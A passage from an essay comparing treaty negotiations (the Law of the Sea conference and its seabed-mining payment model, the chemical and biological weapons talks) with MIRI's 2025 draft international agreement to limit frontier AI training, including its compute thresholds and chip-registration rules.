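Under the package deal, delegations treated no part of the text as final until they could accept the whole. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, coastal states wanted economic zones 200 nautical miles wide, and developing countries wanted a share of the seabed's wealth. Each group would have rejected some of these terms if they had been offered separately. The convention also barred reservations (statements by which a state opts out of particular clauses) except where an article allowed them. Without this rule, governments could have opted out of their concessions while keeping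 their gains.

Under the gentleman's agreement, the conference could vote on substance only after two thirds of the states voting, including a majority of those attending the session, had decided that all efforts at consensus were exhausted. There was also a cooling-off period in which the president would try again to reach consensus. The Group of 77 had more than 100 members and could have outvoted everyone else, but it could not make the industrial powers join a treaty. Until the final session, the conference voted only on procedure, appointments and invitations to observers, according to its Final Act (United Nations, 1982).

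In 1978 the conference adopted a test for revising the composite text. The United Nations' *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups* (1978) contain both the proposed and the adopted wording. Changes had to come from the negotiations, not from "any single person", including the president. The proposal required that an "overwhelming majority" find a change acceptable, but the conference settled for "widespread and substantial support" that offered a much better prospect of consensus.

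The words about a single person probably stem from a dispute in 1977. Evensen had spent weeks on compromise language for seabed mining, but the committee's chair, Paul Engo of Cameroon, altered it before the composite text appeared. The American delegation protested against the changes and the way he had made them. The new test made it harder for chairs to act alone, but it also protected whatever was already in the text. Removing a sentence required broad support, so delegations that liked it could keep it by refusing to agree to a change.

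About 140 delegations were too many to bargain over a percentage, so the conference set up seven negotiating groups for the hardest issues. Each had a core of the countries most concerned, and any other delegation could join. Koh chaired the group on mining finance and narrowed it in stages from about 140 delegations to some 30 experts, and then to four negotiators, from Argentina, Mauritius, Pakistan and the United States. Three of the four spoke for the whole Group of 77.

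Small groups could agree on proposals faster than the governments they represented could read them. In May 1978 the translators did not finish translating the seabed proposals into all the official languages in time for proper study. The Group of 77 accepted the proposals only as a basis for further talks. Machine translation would now remove that delay, but 100 governments would still need time to agree on a reply.

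The six officers who kept the text, known as the collegium, were the president, the three committee chairs, the chair of the drafting committee and the rapporteur-general, who was responsible for the conference's reports. The president and the chairs held office as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, and Amerasinghe remained president even after he left Sri Lanka's delegation. Koh notes that in 1981 and 1982 the collegium met weekly and took every decision by consensus. A group of officers from several regions was harder to accuse of national bias than a single drafter, especially one who worked for a superpower, as the drafters at Camp David had.

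### How a computer model helped to set the price of a mine

Countries that mined on land feared that seabed metal would ruin their prices, so negotiators discussed a production ceiling tied to growth in world nickel demand. British delegate Alan Archer chaired a group of technical experts who worked out what such a ceiling would mean. The experts estimated that one mine might yield anything from 10,200 to 59,850 tonnes of nickel a year. Demand growth of 2 per cent a year could make room for 27 to 35 small mines by 2000, and growth of 6 per cent could make room for 143 to 186. They reported these ranges to the United Nations conference and left the choice to the politicians.

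They also found that a ceiling based only on nickel could protect nickel producers and still flood the cobalt market. In their example, nodules supplied 37.5 per cent of the world's nickel in 2000, and the same nodules would yield about 3 per cent of its copper but 103 per cent of its cobalt.

Koh's group had to decide what companies would pay the new International Seabed Authority. *Getting to Yes* gives the best-known account. India proposed an initial fee of $60 million for each site, and the United States wanted none. The two sides were stuck until delegates learned that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of a seabed mine. The model indicated that India's fee, due about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining close to impossible, but that companies could afford some initial fee. Both governments changed their positions.

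J. D. Nyhart led the MIT group. MIT Sea Grant (1978) describes the model as a deterministic financial simulation, meaning that the same costs, prices and fees always produce the same result. A separate study, *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982), put the gross investment in one operation at almost $1.5 billion in 1980 dollars.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the timing of the fee mattered. Suppose a company needs a return of 15 per cent a year and pays $60 million five years before production. By the time the mine opens, that payment has cost it 60 × 1.15<sup>5</sup>, or about $121 million. An equally costly annual payment A over 20 years of production, for a fee F and a rate of return r, is

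A = F(1 + r)<sup>5</sup> × r / (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−20</sup>)

This gives about $19 million a year. If the Authority discounts future payments at only 5 per cent a year, the same formula gives about $6 million. Any annual payment between $6 million and $19 million would therefore be better for both sides than the initial fee. The Authority would take on more risk, since it would receive nothing from a mine that failed. These rates are invented, but negotiators can use a model like MIT's to look for such trades with realistic rates.

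Koh settled the structure of the payments before the amounts. In May 1978 his group had broad agreement on assumptions and methods of payment, but the fees and percentages were still open. Under the final convention, a company would pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year until production began. It could then choose between two schemes. One charged 5 per cent of the metals' market value for ten years and 12 per cent afterwards. The other charged 2 per cent of market value, later rising to 4 per cent, plus between 35 and 70 per cent of the company's mining profits, depending on how profitable the mine was. The profit-sharing scheme suited companies that feared a bad year, because most of the payment would fall when profits fell.

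Developing countries trusted an American model, although *A cost model of deep ocean mining and associated regulatory issues* (Nyhart, 1978) was written for a US government agency and MIT promoted the work to businesses. How the model was used in the talks seems to have mattered more than where it came from. Because MIT had published it, delegates could question the assumptions and ask what effects their own proposals would have. Its results were awkward for both sides. Quaker and Methodist groups arranged meetings between delegates and the modellers outside the formal sessions, and Koh credits non-governmental organisations with helping developing countries close the knowledge gap.

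Much of the detailed history comes from people with a stake in it. James Sebenius, who wrote *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), served on the American delegation. He and Lance Antrim later wrote about Koh's mediation, and Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues (1982) list Antrim as an author of the 1978 model. Sebenius and Antrim's account fits what Koh reported at the time, but it does not show how much was due to the model and how much to a skilled chair and a negotiating group of four.

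A trusted model can also be wrong. Decades later, the International Seabed Authority (2022) was using a new MIT model in its talks on payments. Southern Fried Science's *Updated financial model for deep sea mining makes more sense fewer dollars* criticised the 2018 version for assuming that all the manganese would sell in a small, high-priced market, and the modellers later issued an update. A similar model for AI could estimate what a reporting rule or an inspection would cost a developer. Its builders would depend on figures that only the developers have, so outsiders would find such errors harder to catch.

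### The American refusal

Under the convention, a mining company needed a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority. This was an unusual arrangement, in which the company would owe duties directly to an international body as well as under national law. The sponsoring state had to supervise the company, and a special chamber of a new tribunal in Hamburg could hear disputes.

Other terms were much less welcome to the companies. Each applicant had to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority would reserve one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. The applicant might also have to sell its technology to the Enterprise. A review conference could eventually change the mining rules for every party. According to the United Nations record, some delegations proposed in the final session that such changes should need ratification by all parties. The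 adopted text required only three quarters of them. If the US Senate had approved the treaty, the country could therefore have been bound by later terms that the Senate had never seen.

President Carter's negotiators had accepted most of the draft by 1980, and the conference expected to finish the following year. In March 1981, just before the session opened, the new Reagan administration announced a review of the whole text and replaced the delegation's leaders. The administration returned in 1982 with a long list of changes to the mining rules. The conference made some concessions, including a resolution that gave priority to companies that had already invested in exploration, but it would not reopen the basic scheme.

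On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted no, as did Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, though those three had reasons unrelated to mining. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained, while France and Japan voted in favour, so even the governments with mining companies were divided.

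The companies had no vote but had influence at home. They advised the American delegation, and *Getting to Yes* reports that before the MIT model, the delegation's knowledge of mining costs came largely from them. One firm, Deepsea Ventures, had claimed exclusive rights to a Pacific site in 1974. Companies also lobbied for national licences, and Congress passed a law providing for them in 1980. West Germany, Britain and France passed similar laws. These laws gave the companies and their governments an alternative to a deal, but a weak one. Few banks would finance a billion-dollar mine on a site that most of the world said the company had no right to, and metal prices then fell.

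### The rewriting of 1994

By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries, and they would have had a Seabed Authority without most of the states they expected to finance it. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal consultations since 1990, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that nominally implemented the seabed chapter but in practice replaced much of it.

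| Subject | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies might have to sell it to the Enterprise | No compulsory sale |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling; limits on subsidies |
| The Enterprise | States help to fund its first mine | It starts through joint ventures, with no duty to fund it |
| Later changes | Three quarters of the parties could bind the rest | That procedure no longer applies |
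| The Authority's council | No seat reserved for the United States by its economic size | A seat for the largest economy, if it joins; groups of states can block decisions |
| Payments | Detailed fees and percentages | Most of them dropped, with new terms to follow |

The drafters avoided the slow amendment procedure by writing a second treaty that prevails over the convention wherever the two conflict. Any state that ratified the convention afterwards accepted both. Most industrial countries then joined. President Clinton signed the second treaty, but the Senate has never approved either one. No company ever paid the percentages that Koh had negotiated with the help of the MIT model.

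The new agreement also gave companies a way to put pressure on the Authority. If a state's company plans to apply for a mining contract, the state can ask the Authority to complete its regulations within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline, it must still consider the application. Nauru used this clause in June 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. According to Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, the effect of the clause is still disputed and the Authority has approved no commercial mining contract. In 2025 The Metals Company applied for an American permit under the 1980 law instead. An AI developer could also seek out a friendly government, since it is easier to build a data centre in another country than to find an ore deposit.

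### Whether the single text succeeded

The case for calling the conference a success rests on the parts of the convention outside the mining chapter. Conferences in 1958 and 1960 had failed to agree even on how wide territorial waters should be. The 1982 text settled that question and hundreds of others, and the 1994 agreement did not change those provisions. According to the United Nations history, states generally judge one another's conduct at sea by the convention, even when they have not joined it. It seems unlikely that 150 governments could have agreed on so much by amending rival drafts.

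Critics argued as early as the 1970s that negotiating the whole law of the sea at once was a mistake. The strongest evidence for their view is that workable rules for seabed mining took until 1994. Changes to the draft needed "widespread and substantial support", a test that counted how many governments favored a change and gave no special weight to the few whose companies would do the mining. A text could therefore pass the test and still be unacceptable to the country with the most capital and technology.

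A negotiation that lasts nine years has to expect changes of government. Defenders can attribute the American refusal to Reagan's election, and Carter's delegation might well have signed. But Congress had passed its mining law while Carter was still in office, so there were warning signs at home before Reagan won, which a chair who asked only the delegates would have missed.

Splitting off the mining chapter would also have been difficult, because developing countries had accepted the navigation rules partly in return for it. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would treat the convention's navigation rules as customary law, so American ships could use the straits without the country accepting the mining terms. The link between the two was weak because other states had no practical way to withhold passage from one naval power. A package on AI would hold together better if its benefits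 were ones that members could withhold, such as advanced chips or access to the best models. If an agreement prevents a dangerous system from being built, it protects every country, including those that refuse to sign.

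## The chemical and biological weapons talks: industry in the drafting and under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons, and it lets international inspectors into private factories. Negotiators finished it in 1992, and 193 states now belong to it. Members also have a trade benefit that is withheld from outsiders. Since 2000, the convention has barred members from trading with non-members in certain chemicals that ordinary industry also uses.

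In 1995 many of the same governments began negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, which a 1972 convention had already banned. Those talks collapsed in 2001. Both negotiations took place in Geneva, needed consensus and moved from a rolling text to a chair's text, so the drafting method alone is unlikely to explain why only the chemical weapons talks succeeded.

### From rolling text to chair's text, 1984–1992

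The chemical weapons talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum with 39 member states in 1992. The Conference and its predecessors had discussed a ban since 1961. According to Ian Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, the main obstacle in the 1970s was on-site inspection, which Western governments demanded and the Soviet bloc rejected outright.

In March 1984 a United Nations report confirmed the use of mustard gas and nerve agent in the war between Iraq and Iran. That year the conference authorised a committee to negotiate the text of a treaty. In April George Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a full draft that included challenge inspections, meaning visits at short notice to a site where another state suspects a violation. Under his draft, these inspections covered only sites that a government owned or controlled. Delegations kept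 working on the rolling text they had begun the year before, and added many of the American ideas to it. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspection in 1987, after which the Americans grew more nervous about their own secret sites.

A rolling text records agreement well, but until somebody sets a deadline, a delegation loses nothing by keeping its objections in brackets. For example, the brackets and footnotes on tear gas stayed unchanged for years. Police forces use tear gas every day, and some governments feared that armies would develop it into a new kind of weapon. Delegations came close to agreement only in the last week of the talks, on a clause that bans such agents "as a method of warfare" but allows police to use them.

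In March 1992 Australia tried to speed up the talks by presenting a complete draft with its own compromises. According to a Federation of American Scientists timeline, the United States welcomed the effort, although the draft departed from several American positions. On 22 June the committee's chair, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, issued a clean text. He explained his choices in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). For most articles he wrote down what the committee had agreed or nearly agreed. He had to find his own solutions for export controls, some details of challenge inspection, where to place certain chemicals on the control lists, and the inspection of factories that made none of the listed chemicals.

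The hardest problem late in the talks came from Russia. Delegations had long agreed that every state would destroy its chemical weapons within ten years, but in February 1992 the Russian foreign minister told the conference that his country might not manage it. Von Wagner sent Moscow a list of questions but had received no answers by the time he finished the draft. He kept the ten-year rule but allowed destruction to start slowly and speed up later. He also let a state in difficulty ask for an extension, which he wanted to make "unlikely but not entirely impossible". All the parties would decide on the request together, and a state that received an extension would have to report every three months instead of every year.

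Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, ten and sixteen years after the original deadline. Both also missed the five-year extension that the final treaty allows. The other parties settled for more reporting and more visits, and the two countries, which had the largest stockpiles, stayed under inspection until they finished. The drafters would probably have done worse by insisting on the deadline or by dropping it to please Russia.

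The United States accepted the chair's text on 23 July. Its negotiator told the other members to take it or leave it as a whole, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. China and Pakistan complained that inspections of their chemical industries would be too intrusive. Von Wagner still offered a small package of changes on 7 August. Developing countries also objected to the Australia Group, mostly rich states that coordinate their export controls on chemicals. Its members promised, in a statement outside the treaty, to review those controls for states that kept to the convention. The leaders at Camp David had used letters in a similar way. The conference then approved the text, and 130 states signed it within two days in January 1993, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history.

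### What the chemical companies did

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. A ban therefore needed inspections at factories that had nothing to do with weapons, and the companies that owned them were at first divided about it.

Chemical companies became involved in the talks in 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. That June, Australia gave the conference a paper on a trial inspection in its chemical industry (listed in CBW Events, an online archive). In a trial inspection, a team tests the draft rules at a working plant. The team learns which records it needs and how long the work takes, and the plant's managers learn what a visitor could copy. Other governments ran similar trials, and Britain practised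 challenge inspections at its own military sites. By early 1989 the committee had one working group on protecting industrial secrets and another on guidelines for challenge inspectors (Conference on Disarmament, 1989).

In September 1989 Australia brought chemical companies together with 65 governments, by the prime minister's count (Hawke, 1989), at a conference in Canberra. *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* in the Los Angeles Times reported that representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban on chemical weapons. An Australian industry delegate called it the first statement that the world's chemical industry had ever made "on anything". The companies needed to repair their reputation because private sales had helped Iraq and Libya to build their weapons programmes. They could also see that they would face inspections, and that the rules would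 be easier to work under if they helped to write them.

Industry experts then advised the negotiators on which chemicals to list, what quantities mattered and how to protect secrets. CSIS, a Washington research institute, later described the American chemical industry as a "valuable partner" in working out the monitoring procedures. The companies had no vote, and governments decided what to do with their advice. But the US government, whose consent the treaty needed, listened to American firms.

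The chemical industry's support mattered most in 1997, when the US Senate had to approve the convention and several leading Republicans opposed it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, lobbied for approval. It warned that the convention's ban on trade with non-members could cost American companies some $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate voted in favour by 74 to 26 on 24 April, five days before the convention took effect. The United States did not submit its industrial declarations until 2000, because Congress and the agencies first had to write rules requiring companies to report.

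### How the convention checks a factory

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful use they have. A fourth group covers unlisted organic chemicals, since a plant that makes them might be able to switch to weapons. Each group has a yearly quantity above which a site must report and a quantity, often higher, above which inspectors may visit.

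| Group | Examples | A site must report above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the reporting level |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

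A whole country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as medicine, research and testing gas masks.

The company sends its figures to the national authority. British law requires companies, universities and individuals to supply this information and to let inspectors in. Anyone who wants to make or keep the most toxic chemicals needs a licence. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The authority combines their figures into a national declaration and sends it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

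The OPCW then chooses sites to visit. For sites with Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the choice is partly random, the government gets five days' notice, and the visit lasts no more than a day. The inspectors compare the plant with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW made about 240 industrial inspections a year before the Covid pandemic. Inspectors often visit the few sites with Schedule 1 chemicals, but a company that makes a common solvent may go many years without a visit.

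Routine inspections cover only the sites that a state has declared, but any party to the convention can request a challenge inspection at any public or private site on another party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states has twelve hours to stop an inspection that it thinks is frivolous or abusive, which requires a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the inspected state may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the team arrives. Inspectors can watch the site's exits while they negotiate with the state over what they may see inside.

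Under managed access, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off screens and limit which rooms the inspectors enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. A company that will not let them study a reactor, for example, might let them test a sample with an instrument that reports only whether listed chemicals are present, which keeps the rest of the recipe secret. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) reports that the American chemical industry helped develop these rules. People who propose inspecting data centres are looking for a similar instrument that can report only the size of a training run.

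A state can still obstruct inspections. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The convention doesn't allow states to refuse inspections on that ground, so the United States would breach it if a president did so.

### Challenge inspections and Syria

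No state is known to have asked for a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. According to *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), the negotiators first thought of it as a dramatic last resort. Governments seem to have treated it as one, since a state that requests an inspection publicly accuses another, may have to reveal its intelligence, and is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. Supporters of the treaty can argue that the threat alone may deter cheating. However, the OPCW's director-general reminded members in 2025 that its staff may not start an investigation and that only states can ask for one (OPCW, 2025).

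Syria was the hardest test. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW's experts soon found gaps in the declaration, and reports of new attacks continued. The members never used a challenge inspection, and the OPCW relied instead on fact-finding missions. In 2018 the members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let it name those responsible for attacks. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which had very little effect on President Bashar al-Assad's government.

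Assad fell in December 2024. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from his regime told the new authorities and the OPCW about a site holding undeclared items. The OPCW postponed a visit because the area was unsafe and advised the Syrians to guard the items where they were, since some might count as chemical weapons. The visit went ahead after Syria supplied the security information in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The inspectors had been right to doubt the declaration. Under Assad, they could establish that something was missing but could not make him produce it. They got much further once insiders could talk and the government wanted them there.

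### The biological protocol, 1995–2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When governments negotiated it, many thought germ weapons had little military value. They learned in the early 1990s that the Soviet Union and Iraq had run large programmes, and in 1994 the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to write a protocol, an additional treaty that would strengthen the convention.

Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, argues in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the mandate ruined the talks before they began. Western governments wanted measures to check compliance. Russia wanted definitions, and developing countries wanted help with biotechnology and fewer export controls. The mandate included all of these because it had to be agreed by consensus.

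Russia then proposed that a site be considered compliant if it held less than a set quantity of germs. Thresholds work fairly well for chemicals because an army needs tonnes of them. But a few kilograms of a biological agent could kill thousands of people, and anyone with a starter culture can grow more in days, so a threshold would have let cheats keep a small stock without being found in violation. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted a panel of experts with the power to overrule a country that refused to export biological equipment. The chemical talks had got past a similar dispute when the Australia Group promised a review. The group still existed, which may be why its critics now wanted a binding rule.

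By 2001 the rolling text had grown to 343 pages, full of brackets. On 30 March the chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a "composite text" of about 210 pages (Rissanen 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*). This draft required declarations from the most relevant sites, some visits to them, and investigations when a state suspected a violation. On 4 May a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan asked to return to the rolling text.

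The mood had improved by the time the final session opened on 23 July. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that some fifty of about 55 participating states were willing to finish the negotiations on the basis of Tóth's text. Even Iran said it would discuss the text. Some diplomats suspected that a few of these governments were being agreeable because they expected the Americans to wreck the talks anyway.

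On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected both the text and the whole approach. His reasons, set out in the U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), were roughly these:

- Inspectors would not find cheats. The United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, and the number kept changing.
- The chemical convention was the wrong model. Weapons chemicals need recognisable plants, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do weapons work.
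- Visits could expose trade secrets and the country's defences against germ weapons, and a rival could damage an innocent company with a false accusation.
- The Senate was unlikely to approve the text.
- Other delegations were using the talks to attack export controls.

Mahley called the proposed system "twice-removed randomness". If one relevant site in ten has to make a declaration, and inspectors visit one declared site in ten each year, a relevant site chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of a visit in any year. A government that hides its programme at an undeclared site has no chance of a visit. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it leaves out the investigations, which could reach undeclared sites. Australia replied that the protocol would make cheating harder, though not impossible, and Brazil replied that no treaty is foolproof.

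The other states could have finished the protocol without the United States. States had recently adopted the nuclear test ban treaty over India's objection. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated that treaty from a rolling text that still had 1,200 brackets in January 1996, according to the Acronym Institute. Its chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, produced a clean text, but India blocked it in August. India objected that the treaty set no date for nuclear disarmament and could not take effect without India's own ratification, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. Australia then took the identical text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. But the treaty still needed India's ratification to take effect. India has never signed it, and it is still not in force thirty years later.

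In 2001 no one tried to conclude the biological weapons protocol without the United States. Diplomats told Rissanen that the protocol would be pointless without the country that had the world's largest biotechnology industry. They said China and Russia would probably stay out too, which would have limited inspections to the remaining states.

### Industry, verifiability or politics

American drug companies had never opposed the protocol as a whole. In 2000, Klotz and colleagues, from the companies' trade association, PhRMA, and the Federation of American Scientists, agreed on declarations, managed access and investigations of suspected violations. They also wanted site managers, instead of officials, to decide what inspectors could see. They disagreed about all other visits, which the scientists thought essential. The companies thought that the risk to secrets and reputations outweighed any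 benefit. A single strain of bacteria can represent much of a company's investment, and an inspector could carry it out on a sleeve.

Some of the industry's arguments were good. If a visit comes with plenty of notice, a cheat can flush the equipment with bleach before inspectors arrive. Industry sources also told Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld, that if an odd detail in a declaration can trigger a visit, honest companies have a reason to declare as little as possible.

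The companies did not always get what they wanted. In July 1998 the American delegation drafted a proposal for "clarification visits" to settle questions about declarations. Three trade associations wrote to the White House asking it to withdraw the proposal. They heard nothing for six weeks, and then the delegation put the proposal to the group. In 2001 the government went much further than the companies had asked. If their objections had decided the matter, it could have offered to finish a protocol with only declarations and investigations.

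The case for verifiability is stronger. Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry, and officials under three presidents said so. But the Clinton administration had accepted that the protocol could not prove compliance and thought it worth having for the openness it would bring. The science changed little between 2000 and July 2001, when a new administration was in office. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, add that the United States had signed statements in support of a protocol for years. They also count only about 16 American working papers among more than 450, against 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa, and doubt that the United States had been as persistently dissatisfied as Mahley claimed. The count is weak evidence, since a delegation can object aloud without writing a paper. Ward offers a better explanation for the low count, that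 American officials spent five years fighting one another over what they wanted.

Ward also thinks the talks would have failed even if Washington had not contributed, because Russia, China and Iran would have held out for terms that no Western government could accept. He may be right. Russia and China were still demanding that the protocol drop investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds, much as American law lets the president refuse chemical inspections. But Ward had worked for the delegation that was blamed for the failure, and his account does not cover the more cooperative statements of late July, which were never tested.

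The protocol was probably easy to reject because verification was difficult, and a change of government probably decided the timing. Industry mattered mainly because it did not strongly support the protocol in Washington. Chemical companies stood to lose exports if the Senate rejected the chemical treaty, but drug companies faced no comparable loss. Drug companies also had less practice with inspectors. Chemical trial inspections began six years before von Wagner's text, whereas the industry scientists CSIS brought together were still planning biological ones in 2004, three years after the talks collapsed.

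## A complete draft written outside government: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement of 2025

In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published one of the fullest drafts of an agreement to limit frontier AI. The draft has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Unlike the chemical and biological weapons talks, the drafting began without a mandate from governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the text as an illustration and many of its numbers as guesses. They expect governments to rewrite it and probably to divide it among several treaties.

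Four researchers wrote the draft, with some help from language models. No government or company had to approve it, so it is not evidence that anyone would sign it. It is more useful as a trial run, because some problems appear only when someone tries to write the clauses.

### The prediction behind the text

The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every kind of mental work, until they can do it safely. Developers train today's models rather than program them line by line, so nobody can directly set a model's goals or be sure how it will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will solve this problem, known as alignment, in time. They start from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present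 methods would cause human extinction.

Their case for a halt depends on a weaker premise, because they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

The preamble goes further than this argument requires. In it, the parties say they are alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent, or worries more about unemployment or a rival's army, might accept the limits but refuse to sign a text containing that sentence. The team expects some supporters to have such reasons. A chair who had asked the parties about their interests would probably list several dangers and leave out the prediction.

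The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which inspectors cannot test for before someone has built it. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is therefore presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors then have to judge only whether a developer broke a numerical limit.

### Training limits and the chip register

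The draft measures training in FLOP and computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
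| Any other training run | Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Needs prior approval and may be monitored |
| Any training run | Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No oversight |
| A linked or co-located set of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a registered, monitored facility |

The ceiling is about a hundredth of the figure in South Korea's rules, which is near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so training it would have been illegal. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using these, but the separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is meant to prevent anyone from substantially retraining them. The team would rather limit models' abilities than their training computation, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

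A developer planning a training run between the two main thresholds would have to show the international authority all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would be on site, and either could refuse permission. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The authority could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the ceiling.

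Each state would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its larger chip clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The draft largely leaves its technical body to work out how inspectors would tell a banned training run from the ordinary use of a model.

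Only members could own large clusters or the machines that make AI chips, and they would normally refuse exports to non-members. The Law of the Sea package offered no benefit that members could withhold from outsiders.

### What sixteen chips can do

Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents escape registration. (Strictly, the draft registers clusters of more than 16 and exempts those of less than 16, which leaves a cluster of exactly 16 in neither group.) The time t that such a cluster needs for C operations is

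t = C / (n × s × u)

where n is the number of chips, s their speed and u the share of that speed they achieve in practice. With 16 chips, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and 40 per cent use, the cluster performs 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Scher and colleagues make a less cautious assumption, 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent use, which is about two and a half times as fast.

| Operations | 16-bit, 40 per cent use | 8-bit, 50 per cent use |
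|---|---:|---:|
| 10<sup>22</sup> (approval needed) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10<sup>23</sup> (limit for retraining) | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> (general ban) | 5 years | 2 years |

The team gives the times for 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> and concludes that an unregistered cluster could reach the lower threshold but would be impractical for a banned training run. The middle row is more worrying. Someone with half a million dollars of unmonitored hardware could download a powerful open-weight model and retrain it past the legal limit in ten weeks to six months.

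The team considers lowering the registration limit to 8 chips, which would double these times and also make enforcement harder. It thinks investigators could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Better algorithms would shorten every training time in the table. The team uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take about 10<sup>23</sup> in two years and 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four. Sixteen chips could then train it in one to three weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

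### Limits on research

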